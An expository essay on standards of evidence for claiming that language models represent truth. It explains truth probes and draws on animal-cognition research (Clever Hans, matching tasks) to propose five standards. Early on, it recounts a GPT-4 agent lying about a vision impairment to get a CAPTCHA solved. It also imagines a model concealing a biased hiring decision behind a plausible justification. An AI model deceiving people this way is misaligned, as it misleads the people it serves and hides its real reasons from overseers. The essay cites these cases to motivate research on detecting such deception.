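# Standards of evidence for attributing a concept of truth to AI systems

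## What it would mean for a model to have a concept of truth

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since 2022, researchers have reported that a model's internal calculations differ depending on whether the sentence it is processing is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded that language models of sufficient size "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". By truth they mean whether a statement is factually correct, not whether it is sincere or correctly answers a question. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", for example, is false in this sense. By 2026, most of the debate is about how widely the claim holds. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from the view that truth can be read from a model's internals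 but has too much structure for a single direction to represent. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the signal is reliable mainly when a model recalls a fact, and breaks down when the model must compute and store intermediate results.

People care whether models have a concept of truth partly because models state falsehoods fluently, sometimes when they seem to have the correct information. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented, in which an agent built on GPT-4 wrote in its working notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told a person it had a vision impairment so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The text revealed the deception in that case, but reading a model's internals would matter most where the text does not. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that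 interviews job candidates, recommends one, and gives a respectable justification when the recommendation is actually based on race or gender.

The other motive is to understand what these systems are. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model "has no notion of truth or falsehood", because all it does is predict sequences. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, rejects this argument because it infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet people came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. The reply seems right, but it only removes an argument against models having a notion of truth. Whether they track the truth in any domain remains an empirical question.

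### Activations, layers and probes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers; one model that Levinstein and Herrmann worked with has 60. Each layer recomputes the list for every token, using that token's current list and those of the tokens before it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Because later tokens don't affect earlier ones, the activation for "The" in "The earth is round" holds no information about roundness. Anything the model works out about the sentence as a whole can appear only in activations from the last word onward, and researchers usually look there.

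A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to activations in order to read off some property. For truth, they collect statements, label each one true or false, run the statements through the model and record an activation for each. The probe has to recover the labels from the activations alone, without seeing the words. The usual choice is a linear probe with a logistic output:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

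Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid maps it into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b, without changing the model, until p is near 1 for statements labeled true and near 0 for the others.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and fitting had produced w = (1, 1) and b = −1. The activations below are invented.

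| Statement | Label | Activation h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Seven is larger than two. | true | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | (2, −2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Two is larger than seven. | false | (−3, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |

The sum of the two numbers separates the true statements from the false ones, but neither number does so alone. The first number is higher for the false "Paris is in Japan" than for the true "Seven is larger than two", and the second is higher for the false "Two is larger than seven" than for the true "Paris is in France". If we plot the four activations as points on a plane, the true statements lie further along the diagonal than the false ones. That diagonal is a truth direction, which means a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

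Several directions can usually separate the true statements from the false ones in the same data. Marks and Tegmark favor a method that requires no fitting, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones. In the example, this gives (2.5, 1.5), which points slightly away from the diagonal and also sorts all four statements correctly once the cutoff is adjusted.

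Activations have so many dimensions that a linear probe fitted to few enough statements can reproduce almost any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test a probe on statements that weren't used to fit it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for instance, describes fitting probes on 80 percent of the statements and testing them on the other 20 percent, and reports the best accuracy in the middle layers.

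Many studies report a probe's performance as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three new true statements get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a true and a false statement, the true one scores higher in all but the pair with 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a cutoff at 0.5, the probe would classify only three of the five statements correctly, but AUROC depends only on the ranking. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, which is a bad result for the probe but still a sign that the activations differ between true and false statements.

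### Tracking truth, believing, and having the concept

People draw conclusions of very different strength when a probe scores well, often without distinguishing them. Take the statement "The pond is frozen."

A thermometer on the bank tracks this statement fairly well. Its reading is low in the weeks when the statement is true and high in July, when it is false. Truth tracking means having an internal state that varies with whether statements are true. This is a weak requirement, since a thermometer tracks temperature without a concept of temperature, and nothing it does depends on the reading. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long philosophical tradition in which thermometers carry information about temperature, as smoke does about fire. It treats probes as a way to find out whether a model carries information in this sense.

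Suppose a dog takes the pond to be frozen and walks out onto it. The dog has a belief-like representation, an internal state that tracks what the system takes to be true and guides what it does. If the ice is thin, the dog falls in, and its mistaken representation explains why. For language models, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than a single well-used state. They ask that the representation be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model.

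The dog's state is about ice, but a person on the bank can also think about whether a statement about the ice is true. She can think that Anna said the pond was frozen, that Anna and the whole village believe it, and that it is still false, in the same sense that "Two is larger than seven" is false. She has a concept of truth, meaning that she represents truth as a property any statement can have, regardless of who says or believes it. (The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nothing can have beliefs without some grasp of this concept, which would mean the dog has no beliefs.) She can recognize that "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" is either true or false without knowing which. A model could likewise have the concept and be ignorant about many subjects.

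There is some good recent behavioral evidence for the step from tracking to belief in models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 differently framed questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains, including screening patients for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, would predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. It did much worse for weaker models.

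That is a substantial reason to describe capable models as acting on degrees of belief, at least in decisions like these. It does not show which activations, if any, encode the number. Nor is it evidence that the models have a concept of truth, because the number for a patient is about that patient's kidneys. A system could have thousands of such states, each guiding different decisions, without representing what the correct ones have in common.

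### What a probe's accuracy supports

The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard interpretation of a successful probe, which is that the model has learned information relevant to the property. But the researcher chose the property by choosing the labels. One could rename the label column in the table above "agrees with Wikipedia" or "most adults would assent" without changing any of the four labels, so the fitting would produce the same weights and the same values of p. The finished probe therefore does not show which of these properties the activations follow.

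Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that would have fit the datasets they used about as well as truth, including being true and free of negation, being true and commonly believed, and being accepted by the scientific community. Each is a confound, a property that varies with truth in the data, so a probe may track it instead. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this problem with their own statements, which they picked for being simple and uncontroversial. They took care to separate true text from merely probable text, but say they cannot tell truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

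Better datasets help up to a point. Including popular misconceptions, for example, helps distinguish truth from common belief. But researchers need labels, and the statements with settled labels tend to be the ones experts agree on. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a test set cannot include "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or a statement about free will, though these are exactly the cases where one would like to know how a model represents them. Mistaken labels are a further problem, because where a label records textbook opinion and the textbook is wrong, a probe that tracks textbook opinion will outscore one that tracks truth.

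Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, discuss harvester ants, which carry dead nestmates out to a refuse pile. The smell of decay triggers this behavior, and the ants will remove almost anything an experimenter has daubed with oleic acid, including a living nestmate. In an ordinary nest, the ants that smell of oleic acid are the dead ones, so an observer who only counted correct removals would record excellent accuracy. Allen and Hauser conclude that the ants recognize dead nestmates but do not recognize them *as* dead. Likewise, an accurate truth probe doesn't show that a model recognizes true statements *as* true. Showing that takes tests like those comparative psychologists devised for animals.

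A representation of truth is especially hard to identify in a language model, because truth is hard to separate from similar properties. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and it responds at full strength only to that bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Researchers can fairly easily check that the direction is specific to this bridge, because there are many other bridges to test. To distinguish truth from a property like "widely believed" or "verifiable", they need statements that have one without the other, and few of the statements that anyone can label with confidence are like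 that.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a man who forecasts stock prices well by reversing the tips of his uncle, who is reliably wrong. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they are not his uncle's beliefs, and the uncle still buys stocks based on his own beliefs. Training fits a probe only to match the labels, so its output may be accurate even if the model's behavior depends on something else.

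For that reason they adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, arguing that misrepresentation adds no explanatory value of its own. With or without the third condition, high accuracy on held-out statements is evidence only for the first, so it supports truth tracking at most.

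Asking a model about truth is not a good way to find out whether it has the concept, because we would expect it to talk fluently about truth either way. A current chatbot will define truth, distinguish it from belief and give examples. But it learned from an enormous amount of text in which people do the same, and its answers were also shaped by post-training, the later stage that makes a model a helpful and honest assistant.

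There is direct evidence that a model's apparent reports about itself can come from the text in front of it. In earlier experiments, models had predicted labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations, which looked like introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well on one version of the task. In another version, they scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy dropped close to that of always guessing the more common label. A model's account of its own grasp of truth could also come from text, and so could a denial, since people have written a good deal about machines that have no notion of truth.

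## How researchers test whether an animal has an abstract concept

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, cannot ask their subjects what they understand, so they have to infer it from behavior. They have learned to be suspicious of high scores, because animals have often reached the right answers without using the ability the test was meant to measure.

### Right answers without the ability

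Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in the early twentieth century, answered questions by tapping his hoof. He tapped out the answers to additions, divisions and fractions, told the time, and "talked" by tapping on a grid of letters. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by having people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and by blocking the horse's view of the questioner. Either change ruined Hans's performance. He had been watching the questioner, who moved slightly, without meaning to, when the taps reached the right number. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (2025), which urges people who test language models to borrow methods from animal research, opens with this case and notes that the owner sincerely believed in his horse's abilities.

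The horse Hans would have tapped the same numbers whether he was calculating or watching people, as long as the questioner stood in view and knew the answer. More correct answers under those conditions would not have shown which he was doing. Pfungst's trials did, because they included control conditions, in which the questioner was out of sight or did not know the answer and the two explanations predict different results.

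In a 1967 experiment, D. N. Farrer trained three chimpanzees on a matching-to-sample task, in which the animal sees one picture, the sample, and has to pick the same picture out of several. According to *Position*, they chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey* (Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos, 1975) describes how they did it. Farrer had used 24 problems with four choices each, and within a problem the choices always appeared in the same places with the same one correct. The chimpanzees had memorized which picture to press in each arrangement, and they still chose correctly when Farrer left out the sample. Their accuracy fell when he faded out parts of a display or replaced the pictures with their mirror images, as one would expect if they had memorized the displays.

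Bruner and colleagues found the same thing in rhesus monkeys that they were training for radiation research. They gave 21 monkeys 40 two-choice problems in fixed arrangements. Eleven monkeys memorized the answers and ten matched, and both groups needed about the same number of trials to reach significant accuracy. With only 10 or 20 problems, nine monkeys out of ten memorized. After long practice, one monkey scored 98 percent on 200 four-choice problems with no sample on display, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

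To prevent this, they counterbalanced the problems. When an apple and a duck appear together, for example, each is correct half of the time, and equally often on the left and on the right, so the choices alone give no clue to the answer. None of the 13 monkeys that trained this way from the start, with the problems in random order, showed more than occasional lucky runs when the sample was missing. The monkeys that had begun by memorizing had been able to match all along, but the first task had not required it. They switched to matching without difficulty, and one of them approached 90 percent correct with the sample while staying in the 50s without it.

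Some monkeys trained on partly counterbalanced problems used both methods, remembering the answers where they could and matching otherwise. An average score can easily hide such differences between problems. Suppose a monkey knows the answers to 14 of 40 two-choice problems and guesses the other 26. It will get about 14 + 13 = 27 right, or 67.5 percent. That is significantly better than chance, although the monkey has learned the answers to only about a third of the problems and has not learned a rule.

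Farrer's result did not reveal a limit of chimpanzees either. Oden, Thompson and Premack (1988), in *Spontaneous Transfer of Matching by Infant Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, trained four infants to match with just two items. The infants then matched new objects and swatches of fabric, although the experimenters gave them no feedback about which choices were right.

### Memorizing and following a rule

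Leaving out the sample identifies only animals that ignore it. An animal could use the sample on every trial and still have learned only facts about particular pictures. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) describes a 1997 experiment in which Wright distinguished this from learning an abstract concept. He used three cartoon pictures (an apple, a duck and some grapes) and offered pigeons two choices at a time. Three possible samples, two possible wrong choices for each, and two positions for the right choice give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 displays. Each pigeon trained on six of them and later saw the other six, followed by displays made of new pictures.

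A pigeon could master the training displays in at least three ways. It could memorize each display as a whole. It could learn a rule for each picture, such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck". Or it could learn to choose whichever picture matches the sample. The table gives the scores that each kind of learning would produce in a pigeon that applies what it learned without error and guesses when what it learned doesn't apply.

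| What the pigeon has learned | Six training displays | Six other displays of the same pictures | Displays of new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each display as a whole | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| One rule for each picture | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Choose the picture that matches | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The training scores are identical, so only the other columns can show what the pigeon has learned. Wright found that pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all before choosing had memorized whole displays. Pigeons that had to peck it 20 times scored as well on new pictures as on the old ones. Some researchers had argued since the 1970s that pigeons learn one rule for each picture and therefore lack the matching concept. In this experiment, a small change in procedure determined whether the birds learned the concept, and those that didn't had not learned a rule for each picture either.

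Real scores are rarely this clear. Katz and colleagues consider an animal that scores 90 percent on training pictures and 70 percent on new ones, where chance is 50. If it applied the concept on half of the new trials and guessed on the rest, it would average (90 + 50) / 2 = 70 percent. But an animal without the concept might also reach 70 percent because some of the new pictures resemble old ones. They therefore treat partial transfer as encouraging but inconclusive, and conclude that an animal has the concept only when it scores as well on new pictures as on familiar ones.

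Resemblance between training and test stimuli is a serious problem because an experimenter may not notice it. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recounts an early experiment in which pigeons learned to match red and green and then did fairly well with yellow and blue. This may not have been transfer, because pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the old responses would have produced much the same score. An animal may also learn the answer during the test if a "new" picture appears several times and the right choice is rewarded, so Katz and colleagues recommend showing each picture only once.

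They followed these precautions in their own experiments on the concepts of same and different. The animal saw two pictures, one above the other, next to a white rectangle. It had to touch or peck the lower picture if the two were the same, and the rectangle if they were different. Training began with 8 pictures, which form 64 pairs. Once an animal had mastered these, the researchers tested it on new pictures, enlarged the training set, and later tested it again. They went up to 128 pictures with rhesus and capuchin monkeys and up to 1,024 with pigeons. After training on 8 pictures, the pigeons showed no transfer. Transfer improved as the set grew, and equaled training accuracy by 128 pictures in the monkeys and 256 in the pigeons.

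To check whether the pigeons had improved only because of longer training or repeated testing, the researchers kept another group on the original 8 pictures for just as long and tested it at the same points. A further group trained on the 8 pictures and took only one test, at the end. Neither group transferred, so the larger variety of pictures must have made the difference. Bodily and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2008 with matching instead of same and different. According to *Position*, their pigeons memorized small sets of pictures (24, for instance) and followed the rule with larger sets of up to 768.

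Many earlier experiments had used small sets, and Katz and colleagues think this explains why some researchers concluded that pigeons cannot learn the concept. Even people need several examples of a rule before they apply it fully to new cases. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that pigeons are also wary of anything unfamiliar. Their accuracy may fall on new pictures for that reason alone. Before concluding from a failed transfer test that an animal lacks a concept, a researcher has to show that the animal had a reasonable chance to learn the concept in training and to demonstrate it in the test.

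The displays can also mislead researchers. In experiments by Young and Wasserman, pigeons learned to tell arrays of 16 identical items from arrays of 16 different ones, but apparently by responding to how much variety an array contained, not by using concepts of same and different. When an array contained some repeats, the birds' tendency to respond "different" declined gradually with the number of repeats. When the researchers reduced the arrays to two items, which contain very little variety even when they differ, the birds fell to chance or responded "same" to everything. Katz and colleagues therefore insist on tests with just two items, arguing that these should be enough for an animal that has learned what it is for things to differ.

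### When the cue cannot be removed

Testing for a concept of number is harder, because adding dots to a picture also changes its other properties. Eight dots cover twice the area of four dots of the same size. If the experimenter shrinks the eight so that the total areas are equal, each has half the area of each of the four. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* states that no single display can control for every property that varies with number. Experimenters therefore control one property at a time, in different displays, and show the displays in an order the animal can't predict. A monkey that always chooses the larger total area will fail when the areas are equal, and one that always chooses the smaller dots will fail when the dots are the same size.

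Brannon and Terrace took this approach in their research on macaques, published in 2000. They first made the total area uninformative, then realized that this made the size of each dot informative. They eventually made seven sets of displays, each of which, according to *Position*, blocked a different way of succeeding without number. As *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes, two monkeys learned to touch pictures in order of number, from one item to four, using 35 different lists in which the items varied in size, color and shape. They then had to order pairs of pictures with numbers from five to nine, which had never appeared in training. They performed well above chance, as did pigeons in a later study with nearly the same design.

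Animals that succeed across the displays may still be influenced by properties other than number. In a 2017 study, *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, monkeys judged which color of dot was more numerous. They were right 88 percent of the time when the more numerous dots also covered more area, and 78 percent when the total areas were equal. The second score is far above chance, so they cannot have relied on area alone, but the ten-point gap suggests that area still influenced them. When an animal responds to both the property being tested and a confound, it makes sense to ask how well it does without the confound.

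### Morgan's canon and killjoy explanations

To guard against reading too much into animals, Conwy Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology, proposed a rule that psychologists now call Morgan's canon. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly explain it. The rule favors what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called killjoy explanations, which attribute an impressive performance to a simpler process than the one claimed. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defended such explanations in a 2010 paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* summarizes two of her examples. Crows that seem to solve a problem by insight may be drawing on their natural repertoire or responding to cues in front of them, and chimpanzees that seem to understand what others are thinking may be following learned and innate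 rules about social situations. Shettleworth adds that such simple processes also explain more of human behavior than people tend to assume.

Under the weak reading of Morgan's canon, a researcher who can explain a result by either a higher or a lower mental process should suspend judgment until an experiment distinguishes between the two. Under the strong reading, the researcher should believe the lower explanation in the meantime. The weak reading is enough to justify experiments like Pfungst's.

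The strong reading is harder to defend. People often justify it by saying that the lower explanation is simpler, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to this, including that different kinds of simplicity can conflict. They conflict in the case of Farrer's chimpanzees. "Choose the picture that matches" is one rule, while the killjoy explanation requires 24. The killjoy explanation assumes a simpler kind of learning but requires the animal to store more. Farrer found that it was correct by taking the sample away. Comparing the two explanations for simplicity could not have shown this. On one reading of his work, Morgan did not rely on simplicity, but argued that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer among species.

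Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, accepts that Morgan's canon is useful against attributing too much to animals. But he argues that it does nothing to prevent the opposite mistake, and that researchers who rely on it alone will be misled in that direction. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", which means defining an ability by an exaggerated picture of human performance and then denying it to animals that fall short. His main example is whether chimpanzees can represent what others see or know. Chimpanzees respond appropriately to what others see when competing for something, but largely fail to when they have to cooperate. Skeptics hold that the ability has to work across very different situations to count. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading skeptic, has conceded that humans do not use this ability in most of their everyday dealings with each other. Skeptics also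 assume that children of about five would pass certain tests that nobody has given them.

Imperfect reliability doesn't prove that an animal lacks an ability either. Buckner imagines a low-ranking animal that has to judge whether a dominant one is angry. If it misses real anger, it may die, while running away unnecessarily does it little harm, so a detector that often gives false alarms serves it well. Whether that detector represents anger depends on how reliable it must be and in how many situations. Researchers have to decide what they mean by "represents" before any experiment can answer that. Buckner takes his remedy from David Hume, who held that when humans and animals perform the same mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. In practice, people should also have to take any test that is supposed to reveal a difference between them and chimpanzees.

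### What a concept would let an animal do

Transfer tests show that an animal follows a rule across new cases. Allen and Hauser ask for more when the concept is of a thing with an underlying nature, such as a tree, a person or death. In a well-known experiment they discuss, Herrnstein and colleagues taught pigeons to peck at photographs that contained trees. The birds recognized distant trees and parts of trees, and rejected near misses such as celery or a vine on a wall. No single visual feature could have guided them. But Allen and Hauser do not think the experiment shows that pigeons have a concept of a tree. A person can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by shape, and do it well, without any idea of what a distributor is. Someone who knows what a distributor does can recognize one with a different shape, and reject an object that has the right shape but does something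 else.

On their account, having a concept of this kind means having a representation separate from the perceptual signs used to apply it. They suggest that this should show in behavior in two ways. The animal should be able to gather information about the thing through various kinds of perception and use it in various kinds of action. It should also be able to revise what it counts as evidence. People once took a missing pulse to mean that someone was dead. Since the arrival of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, they have taken it only as a sign of death, but they have kept their concept of death. The ants that carry off anything smelling of oleic acid could not make such a change, because they have no representation of death separate from the smell.

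Allen and Hauser proposed an experiment for each of these abilities, mainly to think through the difficulties. The first uses vervet monkeys, which recognize their own infants' distress calls. The experimenter plays a mother a recording of her dead infant's call. If she looks toward the loudspeaker as usual, there is no evidence of a concept. If she becomes agitated, she may be surprised to hear a dead infant, or she may think it is nearby. If she stops responding within days, too soon for the response to have faded gradually, she may have used what she saw at the death to change her response to a sound. But a lack of response is hard to interpret, because she might also have missed the call or been busy.

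The second experiment tests what the animal takes as evidence of death. The experimenter drugs one member of a group so that it looks dead, and it later revives in front of the others. The experimenter then drugs the same animal again, and later a different one. If the others react as if to a death every time, they do not distinguish death from its outward signs. If they change their reaction to both drugged animals but still react normally after seeing a companion killed, that would be the best evidence that they have a concept of death. Allen and Hauser acknowledge that the two experiments would distress wild animals or require risky interventions. Later research uses gentler methods to study a related ability in monkeys that learn to ignore unreliable callers.

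### Can any experiment separate a concept from a learned rule?

Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, argues that better controls of the usual kind will never settle whether an animal has a concept such as weight. He describes Candy, a chimpanzee he studied for many years, who crushes a mango with a coconut. She might have a concept of weight, or she might have learned that things which take effort to lift will squash what they land on. Povinelli grants that she has the second kind of knowledge, which is abstract enough to cover coconuts she has never seen. He calls it first-order because it concerns what she can perceive. A concept of weight would be higher-order because weight itself can't be seen.

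Povinelli argues that an animal with a concept of weight would also need first-order knowledge, because the concept has to get its information through perception, but that an animal can have first-order knowledge without the concept. Any explanation of what Candy does therefore has to include first-order knowledge, and that knowledge alone seems to explain everything she does. Povinelli calls this the Asymmetric Dependency Problem. Testing Candy with new objects doesn't solve it. If an object resembles nothing in her experience, she has no way to respond sensibly, even with a concept of weight. If she can tell that it is the kind of thing that squashes mangoes, her learned rule covers it. The objection also applies to Allen and Hauser's experiment with the drug, because animals that have seen a limp companion get up again might simply have learned a new rule about limp bodies.

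Other researchers reply that the learned-rule account is too flexible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this reply from the psychologists Tomasello and Call, who argue that a single hypothesis, that chimpanzees know something about what others see and want, explains the results of many different experiments. The rival account needs another rule for each experiment, and its defenders supply the rule only once they know the result. This is a good reply only when the experiments really differ, because one learned rule may cover all the variants of a single task. The single-hypothesis explanation can also be wrong, as it was for Farrer's chimpanzees, which had learned many separate rules.

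Povinelli's objection is also weaker against some concepts than others. He accepts that animals can have abstract knowledge of relations between things they can perceive, and whether two pictures are the same is such a relation. Even if he is right, the pigeons that learned it from 256 pictures could still have a concept of sameness, or something close to it. His objection is strongest against concepts of things no one perceives directly, such as weight, what another animal believes, or whether a statement is true.

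Taylor, Bastos and colleagues argued in 2022 that comparative psychologists pay too much attention to whether an animal passes a test, because too many different processes could produce a pass. They recommend signature testing, which means looking for the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases that a particular process would produce, since two processes that succeed on the same tasks may still fail on different ones. The drop in accuracy that Farrer's chimpanzees showed with mirror images is one such signature, and it suggests that they had memorized the pictures.

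Number provides a positive example. When people estimate quantities at a glance, they can easily tell two dots from nine but struggle to tell eight from nine. The macaques' accuracy in the 2017 study also depended on the ratio between the two numbers. An animal that had memorized the right answer to each picture would not be expected to show this pattern. An animal that judged area would, because areas are also easier to compare when their ratio is large, but the effect remained in trials where the total areas were equal. Researchers need both results, because the ratio effect excludes memorization and the equal-area trials exclude judgments of area.

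Povinelli could still answer that some set of perceptual rules would produce the same errors, so signature testing does not refute him. But it makes that answer harder to defend, because the rules must now predict, before the experiment, where the animal will fail as well as where it will succeed. Povinelli has reason to welcome this, since he complains that his colleagues test "higher-order thinking" against a crude behaviorism and almost never spell out what an animal with only first-order knowledge would do. Buckner, who disagrees with him about chimpanzees, also wants predictions from precise models of each ability rather than pass-or-fail tests.

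## Turning the animal tests into standards for language models

Suppose a probe sorts new statements about cities into true and false with 95 percent accuracy. This result has more than one possible explanation, as did the scores of Farrer's chimpanzees before he removed the sample. Research on animals suggests five standards that evidence should meet before anyone concludes that a model represents truth.

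### The five standards

The transfer standard requires success to carry over to cases unlike those used in training or in fitting the probe. It comes from testing animals on new pictures and comparing their scores with those on familiar ones. A probe fitted to statements about cities should also work on chemistry, arithmetic and sentences that contain "not". Testing it on held-out statements about cities is not enough, because they share a subject with the statements used to fit it. If the probe falls to chance on the new kinds of statement, or scores false ones above true ones, it does not detect truth in general. If its accuracy drops but stays above chance, the result is inconclusive, because some of the new statements may resemble the old ones.

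The control standard requires researchers to test simpler explanations in cases where they predict a different result, and those explanations must fail. Pfungst ran this kind of test when he had people question Clever Hans without knowing the answers. For a truth probe, one simpler explanation is that the activations follow what most people believe. Researchers can test this with popular misconceptions. If the probe scores them as true even though the model has the correct information, the claim that the activations represent truth fails.

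One team's controls are often not enough. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, recounts a dispute about infants. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and they nearly always reached for the helper. The researchers had run controls for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward motion. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it up, but never bounced when the other puppet pushed it down. When the team made it bounce in both cases, the infants chose the two puppets equally often. The original paper's first author replied with further experiments, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks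 that science needs this kind of exchange and that AI research has too little of it.

The error standard, which comes from signature testing, requires mistakes to be the kind that someone with the concept would make. Someone who has the concept of truth can still be wrong about obscure facts or believe a common myth, but she would not regularly accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A probe that shows this pattern in a model's activations fails the standard. Correct answers can also be informative. Mitchell and her colleagues gave three reasoning models puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one colored grid into another. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. A stated rule may not be the one the model followed, but the gap suggests that the score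 alone overstated how well the models had grasped the rules.

Under the use standard, researchers must show that the internal state causes behavior that depends on truth. Allen and Hauser similarly required that an animal be able to use what it knows about death in various kinds of action. A truth direction fails this standard if altering the activations along it leaves the model's answers and decisions unchanged.

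The fairness standard limits how researchers may apply the other four. A failure is evidence that a system lacks the concept only if the test gave it a fair chance to succeed. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, illustrate the problem with dogs. In early studies, an experimenter moved a treat in a container, left the treat behind a screen and showed the dogs the empty container. The dogs did poorly, so researchers concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. But the container had distracted them, and other tests now suggest that dogs do have this ability. Language models have likewise done poorly at adding large numbers, partly because they process a common number such as "100" as a single token. Their scores rose greatly when researchers reduced this problem. A truth test is unfair if the model never learned the fact in question,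 or if the researcher records an activation before the model reaches the word that settles whether the statement is true.

### Two earlier proposals

Researchers have made comparable lists for language models. The table shows roughly how two of them correspond to the five standards.

| Standard | Herrmann and Levinstein | *Position* |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Uniformity; part of coherence | Vary the test items |
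| Control | No separate criterion | Design controls as an opponent would |
| Error | Part of coherence | Study the kinds of failure |
| Use | Use | No direct counterpart |
| Fairness | Part of accuracy | Meet the system where it is |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter starts with sentences about whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. They chose to require true beliefs, after considering reasonable ones, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet, and because true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, would explain why a model performs well.

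Their coherence criterion adds a test that doesn't require researchers to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe that gives "the number is even" a probability of 0.9 and "the number is odd" 0.8 fails the test, because the two should add up to 1. The probe should also give the same result when a sentence is reworded, as when "the cup is to the right of the dog" becomes "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence alone is a weak test, because a probe could pass it by tracking what is true in some consistent imaginary world.

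Uniformity means that the same method of reading the activations works for every topic. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this on practical grounds, since a representation that changed from topic to topic would be hard to find and use. They allow that a model could track truth separately for each topic and still have beliefs in some sense. But a concept of truth requires representing what true statements have in common, and a model would not do this if it marked true statements about cities in one way and true statements about numbers in another, with nothing connecting the two. Such a connection might exist in a form that a probe at a single layer cannot find, so a failure of uniformity is weak evidence unless the search was thorough.

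Their list lacks a control criterion. They know that other properties coincide with truth in the available data, and they hope that the criteria will work better together than alone. But a representation of what most people believe might satisfy all four. It would be accurate on settled questions and apply to every subject, and a model would often use it to predict what people write. They themselves list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that can pass for coherent.

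*Position* makes adversarial controls a principle and recommends a convention from animal research for separating claims about behavior from claims about what produces it. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers call this "functional" teaching because it looks like teaching but nobody has shown that the adults represent what the pups know. One could similarly say that a model has a functional concept of truth if its behavior meets the transfer, control and error standards while its inner workings remain unknown.

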